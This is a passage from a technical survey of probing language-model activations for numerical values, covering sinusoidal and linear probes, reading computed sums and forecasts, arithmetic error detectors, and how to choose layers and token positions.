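| 237 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 2.809 |

The three wrong candidates are almost equally close, so noise would produce errors of 10 and 100 about as often as errors of 1. This pattern fits the mistakes Levy and Geva counted far better than a noisy representation of the number's size does.

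### Why a linear probe fails on a circle

Suppose a model stores the integers from 0 to 99 only as points on one circle, so that n becomes (cos θ, sin θ) with θ = 2πn/100. The angle gives n exactly. A linear probe predicts n with a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ plus a constant, so its R² can't exceed about 0.61.

The derivation is easiest if the values are spread continuously around the circle and the target is θ, which is n rescaled.

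1. θ is spread evenly from 0 to 2π, so its variance is (2π)²/12 = π²/3.
2. The covariance of θ with cos θ is 0, so the cosine doesn't help. Its covariance with sin θ is the average of θ sin θ, which is −1.
3. The variance of sin θ is 1/2. The variance that a single predictor explains is its squared covariance with the target divided by its own variance, here 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2.
4. R² is the explained share, 2 ÷ (π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.608.

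With exactly 100 integers, the result is the same to three decimals. The best linear prediction is roughly 50 − 32 sin θ, which gives about 50 for 0, 50 and 99. Its typical error is 18. Since 0 and 99 are neighbors on the circle, a weighted sum can't map them to opposite ends of the scale.

All of the information is there, even though an R² of 0.61 would suggest that much of it is missing. Adding perfect waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2 would raise the R² only to about 0.62, because the last digit is a poor predictor of a number's size. Linear probes get a much higher R² on real models, whose activations also contain a component that increases linearly with the number, like the one in the helix.

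### A probe built from waves

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues designed a probe for the input vectors of number tokens, before any layer has processed them. A model has only one such vector for each number. An ordinary classifier, which learns separate weights for every possible answer, could never output 42 if the vector for 42 was not in its training data. Their sinusoidal probe gets around this by describing every candidate answer with waves:

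scores = (W_out S)ᵀ (W_in x).

- x is the model's vector for the number.
- W_in is a learned matrix that reduces x to 100 values.
- S is a fixed table with a column for each candidate from 0 to 999. The column for n contains sines and cosines of n at many preset frequencies.
- W_out is a learned matrix that mixes each column of S into 100 values.
- The symbol ᵀ means transposing the matrix, so that each candidate's score is the sum of the products of its 100 values with the 100 values from x.

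The probe outputs the candidate with the highest score. Because the waves are defined for every n, the probe can score 42 without having trained on it. Each score is a weighted sum of the entries of x, and only the choice of the highest score is nonlinear.

Kadlčík and colleagues divided the 1,000 numbers into 20 groups, trained the probe on 19 and tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each group. They compared the sinusoidal probe with linear probes for the value and its logarithm, and with a version that used binary digits instead of waves. The sinusoidal probe was consistently the most accurate, and it recovered the numbers nearly perfectly in almost all the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tried.

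They also checked that the probe wasn't producing these results by itself. Its accuracy was zero both when they replaced the vectors with random ones and when they shuffled which vector belonged to which number.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. The probe did poorly on its number vectors, which show little of the wave pattern. But the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so it clearly represents numbers accurately. A low score from this probe may only mean that a model stores numbers in another form.

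### From input vectors to every layer

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the method to activations throughout the model. They also made the probe stricter. The matrix W_out can mix waves into complicated shapes that fit the training numbers by accident, so they removed it and tied each internal value of the probe to a single wave:

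score of n = Σₖ (W_in x)ₖ × aₖ sin(φₖ + fₖn).

Here x is the activation, (W_in x)ₖ is the k-th value that the learned matrix W_in computes from it, and n is the candidate number. Training also sets each wave's amplitude aₖ (its height), phase φₖ (where it starts) and frequency fₖ (how fast it repeats). A penalty on the amplitudes favors using few waves.

The tests covered six models and used numbers in recipes, medical codes, dated documents and word problems, with different numbers in the training and test data. Both sinusoidal probes got more than 80% of the held-out numbers right in all but two cases, and more than 90% in most. The weakest results came mainly from the first and last layers, where the numerical information is spread across many more features. In the middle layers, a small set of waves was enough to recover the numbers.

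#### Transfer across layers

In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on one layer also worked on most others, but not on the first and last. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on all layers but one and tested it on the remaining layer, accuracy was close to 100% for the middle layers of all six models. The code therefore stays much the same from layer to layer, mainly because the residual stream carries it forward. The pattern can briefly break down within a layer. The attention output mostly did not follow it, but the feed-forward block restored much of it.

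#### Natural text and synthetic arithmetic

The choice of training text mattered more than the choice of layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on natural text also worked on synthetic arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did well on other arithmetic prompts and did not work on natural text. Most earlier studies used only synthetic prompts, so their probes may be less useful for monitoring a model in practice than their scores suggest.

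The good results on natural text contrast with the R² of 0.51 that Yuchi and colleagues got for numbers in scientific papers, but the tests differ in several ways. Štefánik and colleagues probed for whole numbers under 1,000 and used about 700,000 passages, while the size probe had 4,000 training examples.

#### Numbers that span several tokens

Llama 3 splits 123456789 into the tokens 123, 456 and 789. To find out how much of such a number can be read from the activation at its last token, Štefánik and colleagues inserted numbers of two to six tokens into news articles published after the models' training. The probe recovered the token just before the last one (456 in the example) 99% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the token five places back.

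By contrast, TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates an activation into the model's eventual next-token prediction, recovered the preceding pieces of the number at most about half the time. It recovered none that were more than two tokens back. Someone using only TunedLens would have concluded that the model had already dropped most of the number.

The stricter probe also works on other ordered lists. When trained on the vectors for eleven of the months and tested on the remaining one, it identified 11 out of 12 correctly in every model. It missed only January, seemingly because the formula fails on the first item in a list.

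### Sharpening the wave pattern

If models calculate with these waves, numbers that fit the pattern badly should cause more mistakes. In Llama 3 1B, the probe of Kadlčík and colleagues misread only the vectors for 0, 4, 977 and 999. Of these, only 4 falls within the range of numbers used in their addition problems, 1 to 499. It appears in about 0.4% of those problems, but 4.6% of the model's errors involved a misread number. There was no such excess in subtraction.

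They then adjusted the four vectors until the probe decoded them correctly, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving those numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. The experiment was small, covering four numbers in one model, but the change was in the predicted direction.

Štefánik and colleagues intervened later in the calculation. For each possible answer, they constructed a vector that their probe would decode as that answer with high confidence. When a model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong, they blended the vector for the correct answer into its activation. In the best layers, this fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. This shows that later layers can turn a clean wave pattern into the right digits. It isn't a way to improve a model's arithmetic, because the researchers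 supplied the correct answer.

A cruder test used the probe to find layers in Llama 3.2 3B that often turned the previous layer's correct result into a wrong one, then removed those layers one at a time. For multiplication, one of three removals helped, raising accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%.

### Do nonlinear probes help?

Zhu and colleagues found that their small neural network did no better than a linear probe, and concluded that models encode numbers linearly or nearly so. Kadlčík and colleagues state that their results contradict this, but the two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

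| | Zhu and colleagues | Kadlčík and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 2 to 10 digits | 0 to 999 |
| Where the probe reads | Activation at the last of several digit tokens | Input vector of a single token |
| Target | Base-2 logarithm | The integer itself |
| Measure | Squared error, R², share within 1% | Share exactly right |
| Nonlinear probe | General network with 256 hidden units | Scores built from waves |

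Training a neural network to predict a number's logarithm does little to make it learn the digits after the first two. On Zhu and colleagues' data, a probe that read only a number's length and first two digits would already have an R² of about 0.999998, so reading all the other digits perfectly would add almost nothing.

Other experiments support this explanation. Levy and Geva also read from the last token, in one of the models Zhu and colleagues used, Mistral-7B, and recovered every digit of 92% of test numbers. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, the small neural networks that outperformed linear probes predicted a single digit, not a logarithm.

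But the target can't explain everything. The imaginary two-digit probe would put more than 80% of its readouts within 1% of the true number. The linear probes stayed below 50%, and the neural network did no better, although reading the second digit would have improved its score on this measure. One likely reason is that the network had over a million weights and only 7,200 training examples to learn the waves from, whereas the sinusoidal probe has them built in. Another is that some digits of a ten-digit number may no longer be readable at its last token, as the results on long numbers suggest. Training a sinusoidal probe on the activations that Zhu and colleagues collected would help to distinguish between these explanations.

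## Reading values the model has computed or is about to write

The probes in the last two sections mostly read numbers that appeared in the text. The model must instead compute a sum or a forecast, and it may not have finished by the layer the probe reads. Even if the probe outputs the right number, it may have computed that number from the inputs itself.

### Why results are harder to read than inputs

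A model computes a result over many layers. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) traced sums of three-digit numbers through LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Probes could read the sum from about layers 16 to 19 onward. When the researchers passed each layer's activation directly to the model's output step, the correct token first ranked highest between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. A probe at layer 20 can therefore find a sum before the output step could produce it, but a probe at layer 10 would find little, even if the model goes on to answer correctly.

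A result may also take several tokens to write, and the model may not have computed the later digits when it writes the first. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) trained linear probes on 4,500 additions of two three-digit numbers to read every digit of the sum from the activation that produces the first digit. In Llama 3, which writes a number like 402 as a single token, the probes could read all three digits. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, the probes read the first digit well and the second less well, and they got the last one right less than 24% of the time.

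These two models seem to predict a carry using only the digits one place to the right. That is enough for 147 + 293, where 4 + 9 produces a carry whatever the last digits are. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units, and both models made many mistakes on such problems. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a model with this shortcut would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treated all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so the shortcut should be right about 95% of the time. Gemma scored 97 to 98%, which suggests that it has at least some information about the last digit.

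The size of the numbers is another difficulty. A model continuing a list may be about to write 0.02 or −9,000, and the logarithms that size probes use are undefined for negative numbers.

### The model's answer and the correct answer

A probe for the model's own answer and a probe for the correct answer test different things, as described in the first section, but their labels almost always agree on ordinary arithmetic data. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, gets about 1% of three-digit additions wrong, so the labels would differ on about eight of 800 random problems.

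One remedy is to look only at the model's mistakes. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) did this using trials where a model output the wrong one of about 50 candidate values. A linear probe on the last layer still identified the correct value 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

Researchers can also probe for parts of an answer. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) used separate probes for the correct digit, the digit the model predicts, the incoming carry and the raw sum of the digits in a column. The carry the model actually used has no label, so the researchers inferred it from the model's mistakes, assuming that the model adds single digits correctly. For example, if a model answers 302 to 147 + 255, it has added 1 and 2 correctly in the hundreds column but used a carry of 0 instead of 1.

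### Splitting a forecast into a power of ten and a multiplier

Piskorz and colleagues used probes to predict how Llama-2-7B would continue series of 3 to 40 numbers, which came from sine waves, pulses and random noise. The targets were the model's own answers. The probes predicted the mean and median of 100 samples from the model, as well as its greedy answer, which is what it writes if it always picks the most likely next token.

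The probe joins the activations at the final comma from the last eight layers into one list of 32,768 entries. Two small neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 units, then each compute part of the prediction. Piskorz and colleagues call the combination a magnitude-factorised probe.

1. Split the target into a power of ten and a multiplier. The order of magnitude of a number y is m = ⌊log₁₀|y|⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 347, m is 2 and the multiplier is 3.47. For −0.052, m is −2 and the multiplier is −5.2.
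2. Train a classifier that gives each order of magnitude a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct order.
3. Freeze the classifier and train a regressor, which receives the activations together with a candidate power of ten and outputs a multiplier r. Its loss is the squared gap between the true multiplier and the r for the order that the classifier considers most likely.
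4. To make a prediction, take the three most likely orders and add up probability × r × 10ᵐ.

Suppose the mean of the model's samples is 347 and the networks produce these outputs:

| Power of ten | Probability | Multiplier r | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 3.4 | 340 | 329.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 9.1 | 91 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 1,100 | 11.0 |

The prediction is 342.6, about 1.3% too low. The classifier's loss is −ln 0.97 = 0.03, and the regressor's is (3.40 − 3.47)² = 0.005. If the target were 0.347 and the probe made the same relative errors, neither loss would change, so small numbers count as much as large ones in training.

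The classifier is the weak point of the design. If it had instead put 97% on 1,000 and 1% on 100, the prediction would have been about 1,072, roughly three times the target. Classifier mistakes do less harm when the target is near a boundary between powers of ten. For a target of 990, the regressor can output 9.9 for hundreds and 1.0 for thousands, and both give nearly the right number.

Training in two phases worked better than training both networks at once. Splitting the probe also helped. On numbers between −1 and 1, the split probe had a squared error of 0.006 for the mean and 0.015 for the greedy answer, compared with 0.009 and 0.026 for an ordinary network with the same number of hidden units. Training the ordinary network on logarithms raised its error for the greedy answer to 0.040. Results from the ordinary network alone would therefore have understated how much information the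 activations contain.

### How good the forecasts' readouts are

On the combined data, where forecasts ranged from thousandths to thousands, the classifier got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast is usually about the same size as the numbers before it in the model's input.

The dataset with values between −1 and 1 is a better test. The next token there is usually a 0 or a minus sign, so to predict 0.35 the probe needs information about digits the model hasn't written yet. The probe's squared error for the mean was 0.006, a typical miss of 0.08. Predicting the average of the series, the best simple baseline, gave 0.035, and repeating the last value gave 0.087. Always guessing the average of the training data gave 0.260, which is roughly the variance of the target, so the probe's R² is about 0.98. The average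 of the series alone would reach 0.87.

The results for the mean were similar in four other models, with squared errors of 0.007 to 0.009. In all of them, the greedy answer was harder to read than the mean. Piskorz and colleagues suspect this is because the greedy answer results from a chain of single-token choices and doesn't directly summarize the model's distribution.

The experiment's design makes the scores look better than they might be elsewhere. The series were overlapping windows cut from the same longer curves, and the random split put windows from one curve into both the training and the test data. The probe also has about 34 million weights, so it might itself have learned to continue the series from the numbers stored in the activations. The simple baselines involved no training, so a network of the same size trained on the raw series would be a fairer comparison.

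For practical use, it matters little whether the model or the probe computes the forecast. The probe's squared error against the true next value of the series was 0.0562, compared with 0.0555 for the mean of 100 samples. That is about as accurate as averaging 20 to 25 samples. A probe readout takes 0.034 seconds, including the model's pass over the series, while generating one number takes 1.59 seconds and generating 100 takes 3.28. The probe saves time only once it is trained, which requires 100 samples for each of tens of thousands of series and has to be repeated for every model.

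### Reading the spread of the answers

The same probe can estimate how much the model's answers vary from sample to sample. Piskorz and colleagues trained it to predict seven quantiles, such as the 95% quantile, which is the value that 95% of the samples fall below. Each quantile has its own classifier and regressor, and here training the two together worked as well as training them in phases.

The regressors learn from the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a prediction q and one sample y, it is

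- τ × (y − q) if the sample is above the prediction,
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below.

With τ = 0.95 and q = 0.40, a sample of 0.50 adds a loss of 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, and a sample of 0.30 adds 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. A sample above q adds 19 times as much loss as one equally far below it, so training pushes q up until only one sample in 20 lies above it. The regressors again work with multipliers, so each sample is first divided by the quantile's power of ten.

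The quantiles combine into intervals. The range from the 5% to the 95% quantile, for instance, should contain 90% of the samples. For Llama-2-7B, the results on the four synthetic datasets were close to the targets:

| Intended share of samples (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 48.2–52.7 |
| 90 | 90.5–91.3 |
| 95 | 95.4–96.1 |

These shares are averages, so intervals that are too wide for some series can offset intervals that are too narrow for others. The probe's estimates of individual quantiles were much less accurate in the tails. On the dataset with values between −1 and 1, the probe missed the median by 0.05 on average, but the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles by about 0.6. Part of this error comes from the labels, because only two or three of 100 samples lie beyond each of these quantiles.

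#### New lengths and real data

A probe trained only on series of 10 to 20 numbers also gave reasonable intervals for shorter and longer series, though its coverage was slightly less accurate than that of a probe trained on series of 3 to 40 numbers.

The probes did less well on real data. Piskorz and colleagues used about 45,000 sequences from 31 public datasets, such as airline passengers and US births. When the training and test sequences came from the same datasets, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples. They contained 82.1% on datasets that the probe had not seen in training, and 67.7% when the probe was trained only on synthetic series.

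The researchers suspect that the range of the numbers causes most of the trouble. Samples in the real data went up to 10¹³, while the synthetic data stopped at 10,000. The classifier can choose only among orders of magnitude that occur in its training data, so the probe trained on synthetic data could not label a forecast as being in the billions.

### Reading a sum at the equals sign

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan built a dataset of 800 additions of three-digit numbers, about half of which Gemma 2 2B got wrong, so that they could distinguish the correct answer from the model's. They read the activation at the equals sign, just before the model writes the first digit of the sum, and probed only for that digit. It was wrong in all but one of the 3,329 incorrect answers the model gave to about 320,000 problems.

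They compared four probes at each of the 26 layers:

- A linear probe computes one weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest digit.
- A circular probe computes two weighted sums and turns their angle into a digit, like the digit probes in the previous section.
- A logistic probe computes ten weighted sums, one for each digit, and picks the digit with the highest.
- A small neural network has 512 hidden units.

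The linear probe did badly at every layer. The other three probes improved with depth and levelled off in the last four or five layers at about 92% accuracy for the model's own digit. They also exceeded 90% for the correct digit.

The logistic probe also uses only weighted sums, so reading the digit does not require a neural network. The linear probe fails because the activations for different first digits form a circle in Gemma's later layers, and a single weighted sum can't recover the digit from a circle.

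A missed carry would explain why one activation contains both the model's wrong digit and the correct one. If the model is uncertain whether the first digit of 147 + 255 is 3 or 4, both digits could be readable at the equals sign, and a probe could use the context to identify the correct one.

### Detecting mistakes

If a probe for the model's output digit and a probe for the correct digit disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Sun and colleagues built error detectors this way, and also trained a single small network to predict directly whether the digit would be right. Most versions were more than 90% accurate in the later layers, and the best reached about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

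These figures apply to data in which half the answers are wrong. In ordinary use, Gemma 2 2B makes about 104 mistakes in 10,000 sums. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both correct and wrong answers would catch 99 of them but also flag 495 correct answers, so only one in six flagged answers would be wrong.

A detector might also recognize difficult problems instead of mistakes. Baeumel and colleagues found that first-digit errors are concentrated in problems whose tens digits add to 9. If all of Gemma 2 2B's mistakes had this cause, flagging every such problem would catch every mistake and wrongly flag about 10% of the correct answers. On balanced data, this would be 95% accurate without any information about the model's answer.

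This is why a detector needs to be compared with simple features of the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a baseline using ten features of the visible answer matches or beats probes on activations when models write out their answers.

The detectors did carry over to other texts. Sun and colleagues applied detectors trained on plain sums to word problems that the model solved step by step, writing each step as an equation. Their accuracy was about 85%, nearly the same as that of detectors trained on the word problems themselves. When the model wrote its steps in free form, the best detector, trained on plain sums with numbers of up to five digits, was 72% accurate.

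They also used a detector to trigger a second attempt. Among 685 steps, it flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 correct ones. Asking the model to redo the flagged steps fixed at most 21 of the 178 wrong ones (11.8%), and most wordings of the request spoiled none of the correct ones.

### Running sums between the inputs and the answer

When a model adds many numbers without writing any steps, it might keep a running total. In 13 + 24 + 41 =, the activation at the second plus sign would then contain 37. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *States Hidden in Hidden States*, looked for such totals in Qwen-72B. Their probe, a small neural network, had to choose the right total from ten possibilities.

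In the later layers, the probe was right 100% of the time at the second plus sign, 99% at the third, 74% at the fourth, 62% at the fifth and 37% at the final equals sign. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model adds the numbers in sequence and loses precision along the way. In the first ten layers, the probe's accuracy fell much less, from 92% to 75%.

Chen and colleagues then told the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple". The readout became much worse in the later layers but stayed as good as before in the first ten. They take this to mean that the early layers add up the numbers whatever the task. Another possible explanation is that those layers hold only the separate numbers and the probe adds them.

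One test of whether the model uses its running totals blocked all tokens after the first plus sign from reading the first number directly. The model still answered some problems correctly, although its accuracy dropped considerably. But only one number comes before the first plus sign, so there is no running total at that point. The experiment shows that information about a number can travel through the plus sign after it, but it doesn't show that the model stores running totals.

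Later work found that smaller models can add numbers without keeping running totals. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied sums of three numbers in Llama-3-8B. For roughly the first half of the layers, they replaced each token's activation with its average over many problems containing the same token, which removed all information about the other numbers. After that, only the last token could read from the others, and only for two layers. The model still solved 99.5% of the problems it had solved before, even though no earlier position could add numbers together. This doesn't prove that the unmodified model never forms a running total, and the sums were much shorter than those Chen and colleagues gave to a model nine times the size.

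Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on two-step problems with a sub-answer b = d₁ ± d₂ and a final answer k ± b. When the model answered directly, a probe at the last token of the prompt read the sub-answer with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. But replacing the whole activation at that token with one from another problem left the answer unchanged. Merin then replaced the activations at all five positions between the sub-answer's equation and the token just before the answer. The answer changed as expected for a stored sub-answer in only 0.2 to 0.3% of cases, compared with 88 to 90% when Merin replaced the activations at one of the original numbers. The model seems to go back to the original numbers at the end, although Merin could not rule out that it carries a weak version of the final answer forward.

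Counting may work differently. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) used linear probes to recover a running count in six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. In three of them, shifting the stored count at the positions of the items changed the model's answer. The same shift had no effect on the answer in the other three, although the probes recovered the count just as well.

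### When the probe may be doing the arithmetic

Researchers often prefer linear probes because they are too simple to do much calculation. For addition, that protection fails. If one weighted sum of an activation gives a and another gives b, then adding their weights gives a third weighted sum that outputs a + b:

wₐ·h + w_b·h = (wₐ + w_b)·h.

A linear probe can output the sum of two numbers even if the model never added them, as long as both can be read linearly from the same activations. It can't multiply them, but a small neural network used as the probe can. There are only 100 pairs of digits, so the network could even memorize their products.

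Sun and colleagues checked for this by probing the inputs as well. At layer 5, small networks recovered the digits of both numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy, but probes for the first digit of the sum did well only in much deeper layers. The probes evidently could not do the addition from the inputs alone, which is unsurprising with just 560 training examples. The check does not rule out that a probe finishes a calculation the model has half done. Sun and colleagues think it most likely that their probes refine partial, noisy information about the correct answer.

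Their probe for the model's own digit is harder to explain as the probe doing the addition itself. A probe that added the two numbers correctly would disagree with the model on every problem the model got wrong, so it would score 50% on data balanced between right and wrong answers. Their probe scored about 92%, so it must have picked up something specific to the model's answer, or at least learned which problems the model gets wrong and how.

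As a baseline for correct answers and intermediate values, Merin measured how well a linear probe predicts them from the digits of the problem alone. If a probe on the activations is more accurate than this, the activations combine the numbers rather than just storing them side by side. They might still combine them in a way the problem doesn't ask for, so Merin also compared problems that differ only in whether they call for a sum or a difference. If the model has computed the value, the sum should fit the activations better in the first case and the difference in the second. In the two-step problems, the activations combined the numbers at every position Merin tested. It remained unclear whether the combination followed the plus or minus sign, because the difference fit better in both cases.

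## Choosing the layer and the token position

A number can be easy to read from the activations at one token and layer but unreadable one token away or ten layers later. A researcher who probes only the last token at the last layer may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the value. Probing many tokens and layers reduces that risk, but the highest of several hundred scores is partly due to luck.

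### How values move and fade

A value can appear no earlier than the token that completes it, such as a number's last digit or a sum's second operand. Attention can then copy the value to later positions, but only in certain layers. Before those layers, a probe at a later position will score no better than chance.

A value can also become harder to read at the same position in later layers. Layers only add to the residual stream, but a layer can add a vector that cancels the value, or add so much other information that a linear probe can no longer separate the value from the rest.

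Shkolnikov (2026) used linear probes to predict how far the fingers were bent in photographs of hands. In DINOv2, an image model trained on pictures without labels, R² rose from 0.11 at layer 4 to 0.52 at layer 20. But in the language layers of Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both pictures and text, R² fell from 0.51 at the first layer to 0.36 at layer 16 and 0.18 at the last. The probes read an average over all tokens, so the information about the angles in Gemma may have moved to a few tokens that contribute little to the average, rather than fading everywhere.

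### Word problems: operands that arrive at layer 40

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, read the activation at the token just before the answer in all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. They prompted the model to answer word problems without showing its reasoning. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. They used 1,200 problems that the model solved this way. It solves only about 24% of such problems, so the results describe only the cases where it succeeds.

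The problems came from templates with changeable names and numbers, and no template appeared in both the training and the test data. The accuracy of the probes changed sharply with depth:

| Content | Earlier accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Names and things in the story, such as "Janet" and "ducks" | 0.78 before layer 22 | 0.53, about chance, from layer 22 |
| Numbers in the calculation | Chance before layer 40 | 0.77 at layer 40 |
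| Final answer | Chance at layer 40 | 0.93 at layer 80 |

The numbers are in the prompt, but they reach the answer position only halfway through the model, so a probe at that position in layer 30 would miss them.

These probes predict whether a particular number belongs to the problem. They show that information about the numbers appears at layer 40, but not how accurately a regression probe could read the 16.

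Attention moves information about the result to the answer position. Qu and Gomes replaced the activation at that position with one from a problem that had the same wording but different numbers. This moved the model 12% of the way toward the other problem's result at layer 39 and 48% at layer 40. Replacing only layer 40's attention output moved it 32% of the way, while replacing the feed-forward output had almost no effect.

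The right token position depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy in recovering the numbers and the answer from the token just before the reasoning began was close to chance at every layer. The model worked them out later, as it wrote.

The right layer depended on the model. The numbers became readable at layer 32 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and at layer 37 of 48 in Qwen-2.5-14B. Both layers are about three quarters of the way through the model, compared with half in Llama. Neither a layer's number nor its relative depth therefore carries over from one model to another.

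### Number sequences: a step that lasts and a number that fades

To continue a number sequence, a model may need to combine values from positions far apart. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, built sequences of 29 numbers in which the steps between consecutive numbers start repeating partway through. One sequence contains 411, 417, 409 near the middle and ends with 444, 450, a step of +6. The earlier +6, from 411 to 417, is followed by −8, so the next number is 450 − 8 = 442. Over 10,000 such sequences, the model's answers were off by 4.3 on average.

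Every number and every comma in these sequences is a single token, so the position of each value is known. The −8 belongs to token 27, which is the 409, and the 450 is token 57. Chowdhury and colleagues trained linear probes at both positions:

- At token 27, the step size became readable after about layer 7, with an R² above 0.8. It stayed fairly stable through layer 16.
- At token 57, the last number was easy to read in the early layers but faded steadily after layer 8. The researchers suggest that it becomes entangled with other information.
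- Probes for the step size at token 57 had a negative R².

The design of the probes may exaggerate these contrasts. Each probe had 4,096 weights, 4,500 training examples and no ridge penalty. If activations are normally distributed, the squared error of ordinary regression on new data is about n ÷ (n − p) times the smallest a linear probe could achieve, where n is the number of training examples and p the number of weights. Here that is 4,500 ÷ 404, or about 11 times.

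| R² of the best possible linear probe | Expected R² of the fitted probe |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 |

A small loss of information about the last number could therefore look like a steep decline, and a negative R² at token 57 doesn't show that the step size is absent there. An R² above 0.8 under these conditions means the step size is very clear at token 27.

An intervention supports the result for token 27 without relying on the probes. Chowdhury and colleagues ran the model on a sequence consisting only of 100s and inserted activations from a real sequence, one position at a time. They also inserted the vectors that determine which positions the final comma attends to. From about layer 15 onward, inserting the activations at token 27 made the model much more likely to answer 100 plus the real sequence's step. The model therefore seems to move the step from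 token 27 to the final comma in the middle layers.

### Filler tokens and other detours

A value may also sit at tokens unrelated to it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The researchers put filler between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1, 2, 3. Filler carries no information about the question, but it gives the model more positions to compute in. With filler, accuracy on these sums rose from 21% to 24% in DeepSeek and from 27% to 36% in Kimi. DeepSeek's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%.

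The researchers read the activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an earlier layer and needs no training. With ten filler dots, the first atomic number appeared mostly at the first few dots and the second at later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were still readable but the sum was not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them. Without filler, the sum was readable at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers were faint.

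Attention followed the same route. At layer 40 of DeepSeek, as much as 15.8% of the answer position's attention went to the question when there was no filler. With filler, 3–4% went to the question and 13–18% to the dots.

These positions also affected the model's answer. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that differed only in the first element and copied what attention stores at the filler tokens from one question to the other. Copying all 53 filler positions moved the source question's answer up 70 places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Copying only the 12 positions where the logit lens could read the first atomic number moved it up 65 places, and copying only the remaining 41 moved it up 12.

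A probe fixed to one dot would be fragile, because the position where the second number was clearest shifted by up to four when the researchers ran DeepSeek at higher numerical precision. Their decoding method instead sums each token's logit-lens scores over all filler positions and the second half of the layers. When the models answered a sum correctly, the two atomic numbers were the top two numbers in the resulting ranking 35% of the time for DeepSeek and 74% for Kimi.

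Two inputs to the same calculation can also be readable at different token positions. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a three-layer model that "thinks" in six positions holding vectors instead of words. The model had to multiply two numbers and add 1, then multiply the result by a third number and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. The intermediate result was readable at all six thought positions. The third number was not readable at any of them, but a probe at the answer position gave the correct value a probability of about 0.85.

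Interventions supported the same conclusion. When Liang and Pan corrupted the third number, restoring the original activations at the thought positions recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring them at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it. A search limited to the thought positions would have missed one of the two numbers that the last step needs.

### A search procedure

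These cases suggest a search that starts with the task and covers more than one place.

1. List the positions where the task needs the value. For the 9 in "2 + 3 × 3 =", these are the second 3 and the equals sign. In longer prompts, add the last token of each number, any filler or reasoning tokens, and the token just before the answer. Define positions by their role, such as "last digit of the first number", because the count of tokens varies between prompts. The same list is useful for anyone who later trains the model to hold a value at chosen positions.
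2. Fit the same kind of probe at every layer for each position, with the same training examples. This is cheap, since one run of the model on each input yields the activations for all layers and positions.
3. Choose the layer and position on validation data, like any other setting, and score only that choice on the test data.
4. Report the scores for the whole grid, including the places where the probe failed, and how many combinations the search covered.

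The full grid also helps readers judge whether the best score reflects a real signal. Neighboring layers usually have similar activations, so a real signal tends to produce good scores across several adjacent layers. A single high score surrounded by poor ones is more likely to be luck.

### Why the best test score is too high

Suppose a yes-or-no probe has nothing to find, so its true accuracy is 50% everywhere. The six-token prompt above gives 192 combinations of layer and position in Llama-2-7B. With 200 test examples, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

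√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 3.5 percentage points.

The highest of 192 independent scores is, on average, about 2.7 standard deviations above the true value. The best combination of layer and token position would therefore score about 60%, although none of the activations contain the answer. If the researcher chose the combination using validation data instead of test data, its expected test score would be 50%. The inflation is usually smaller in practice, because scores from similar activations on the same test examples are correlated.

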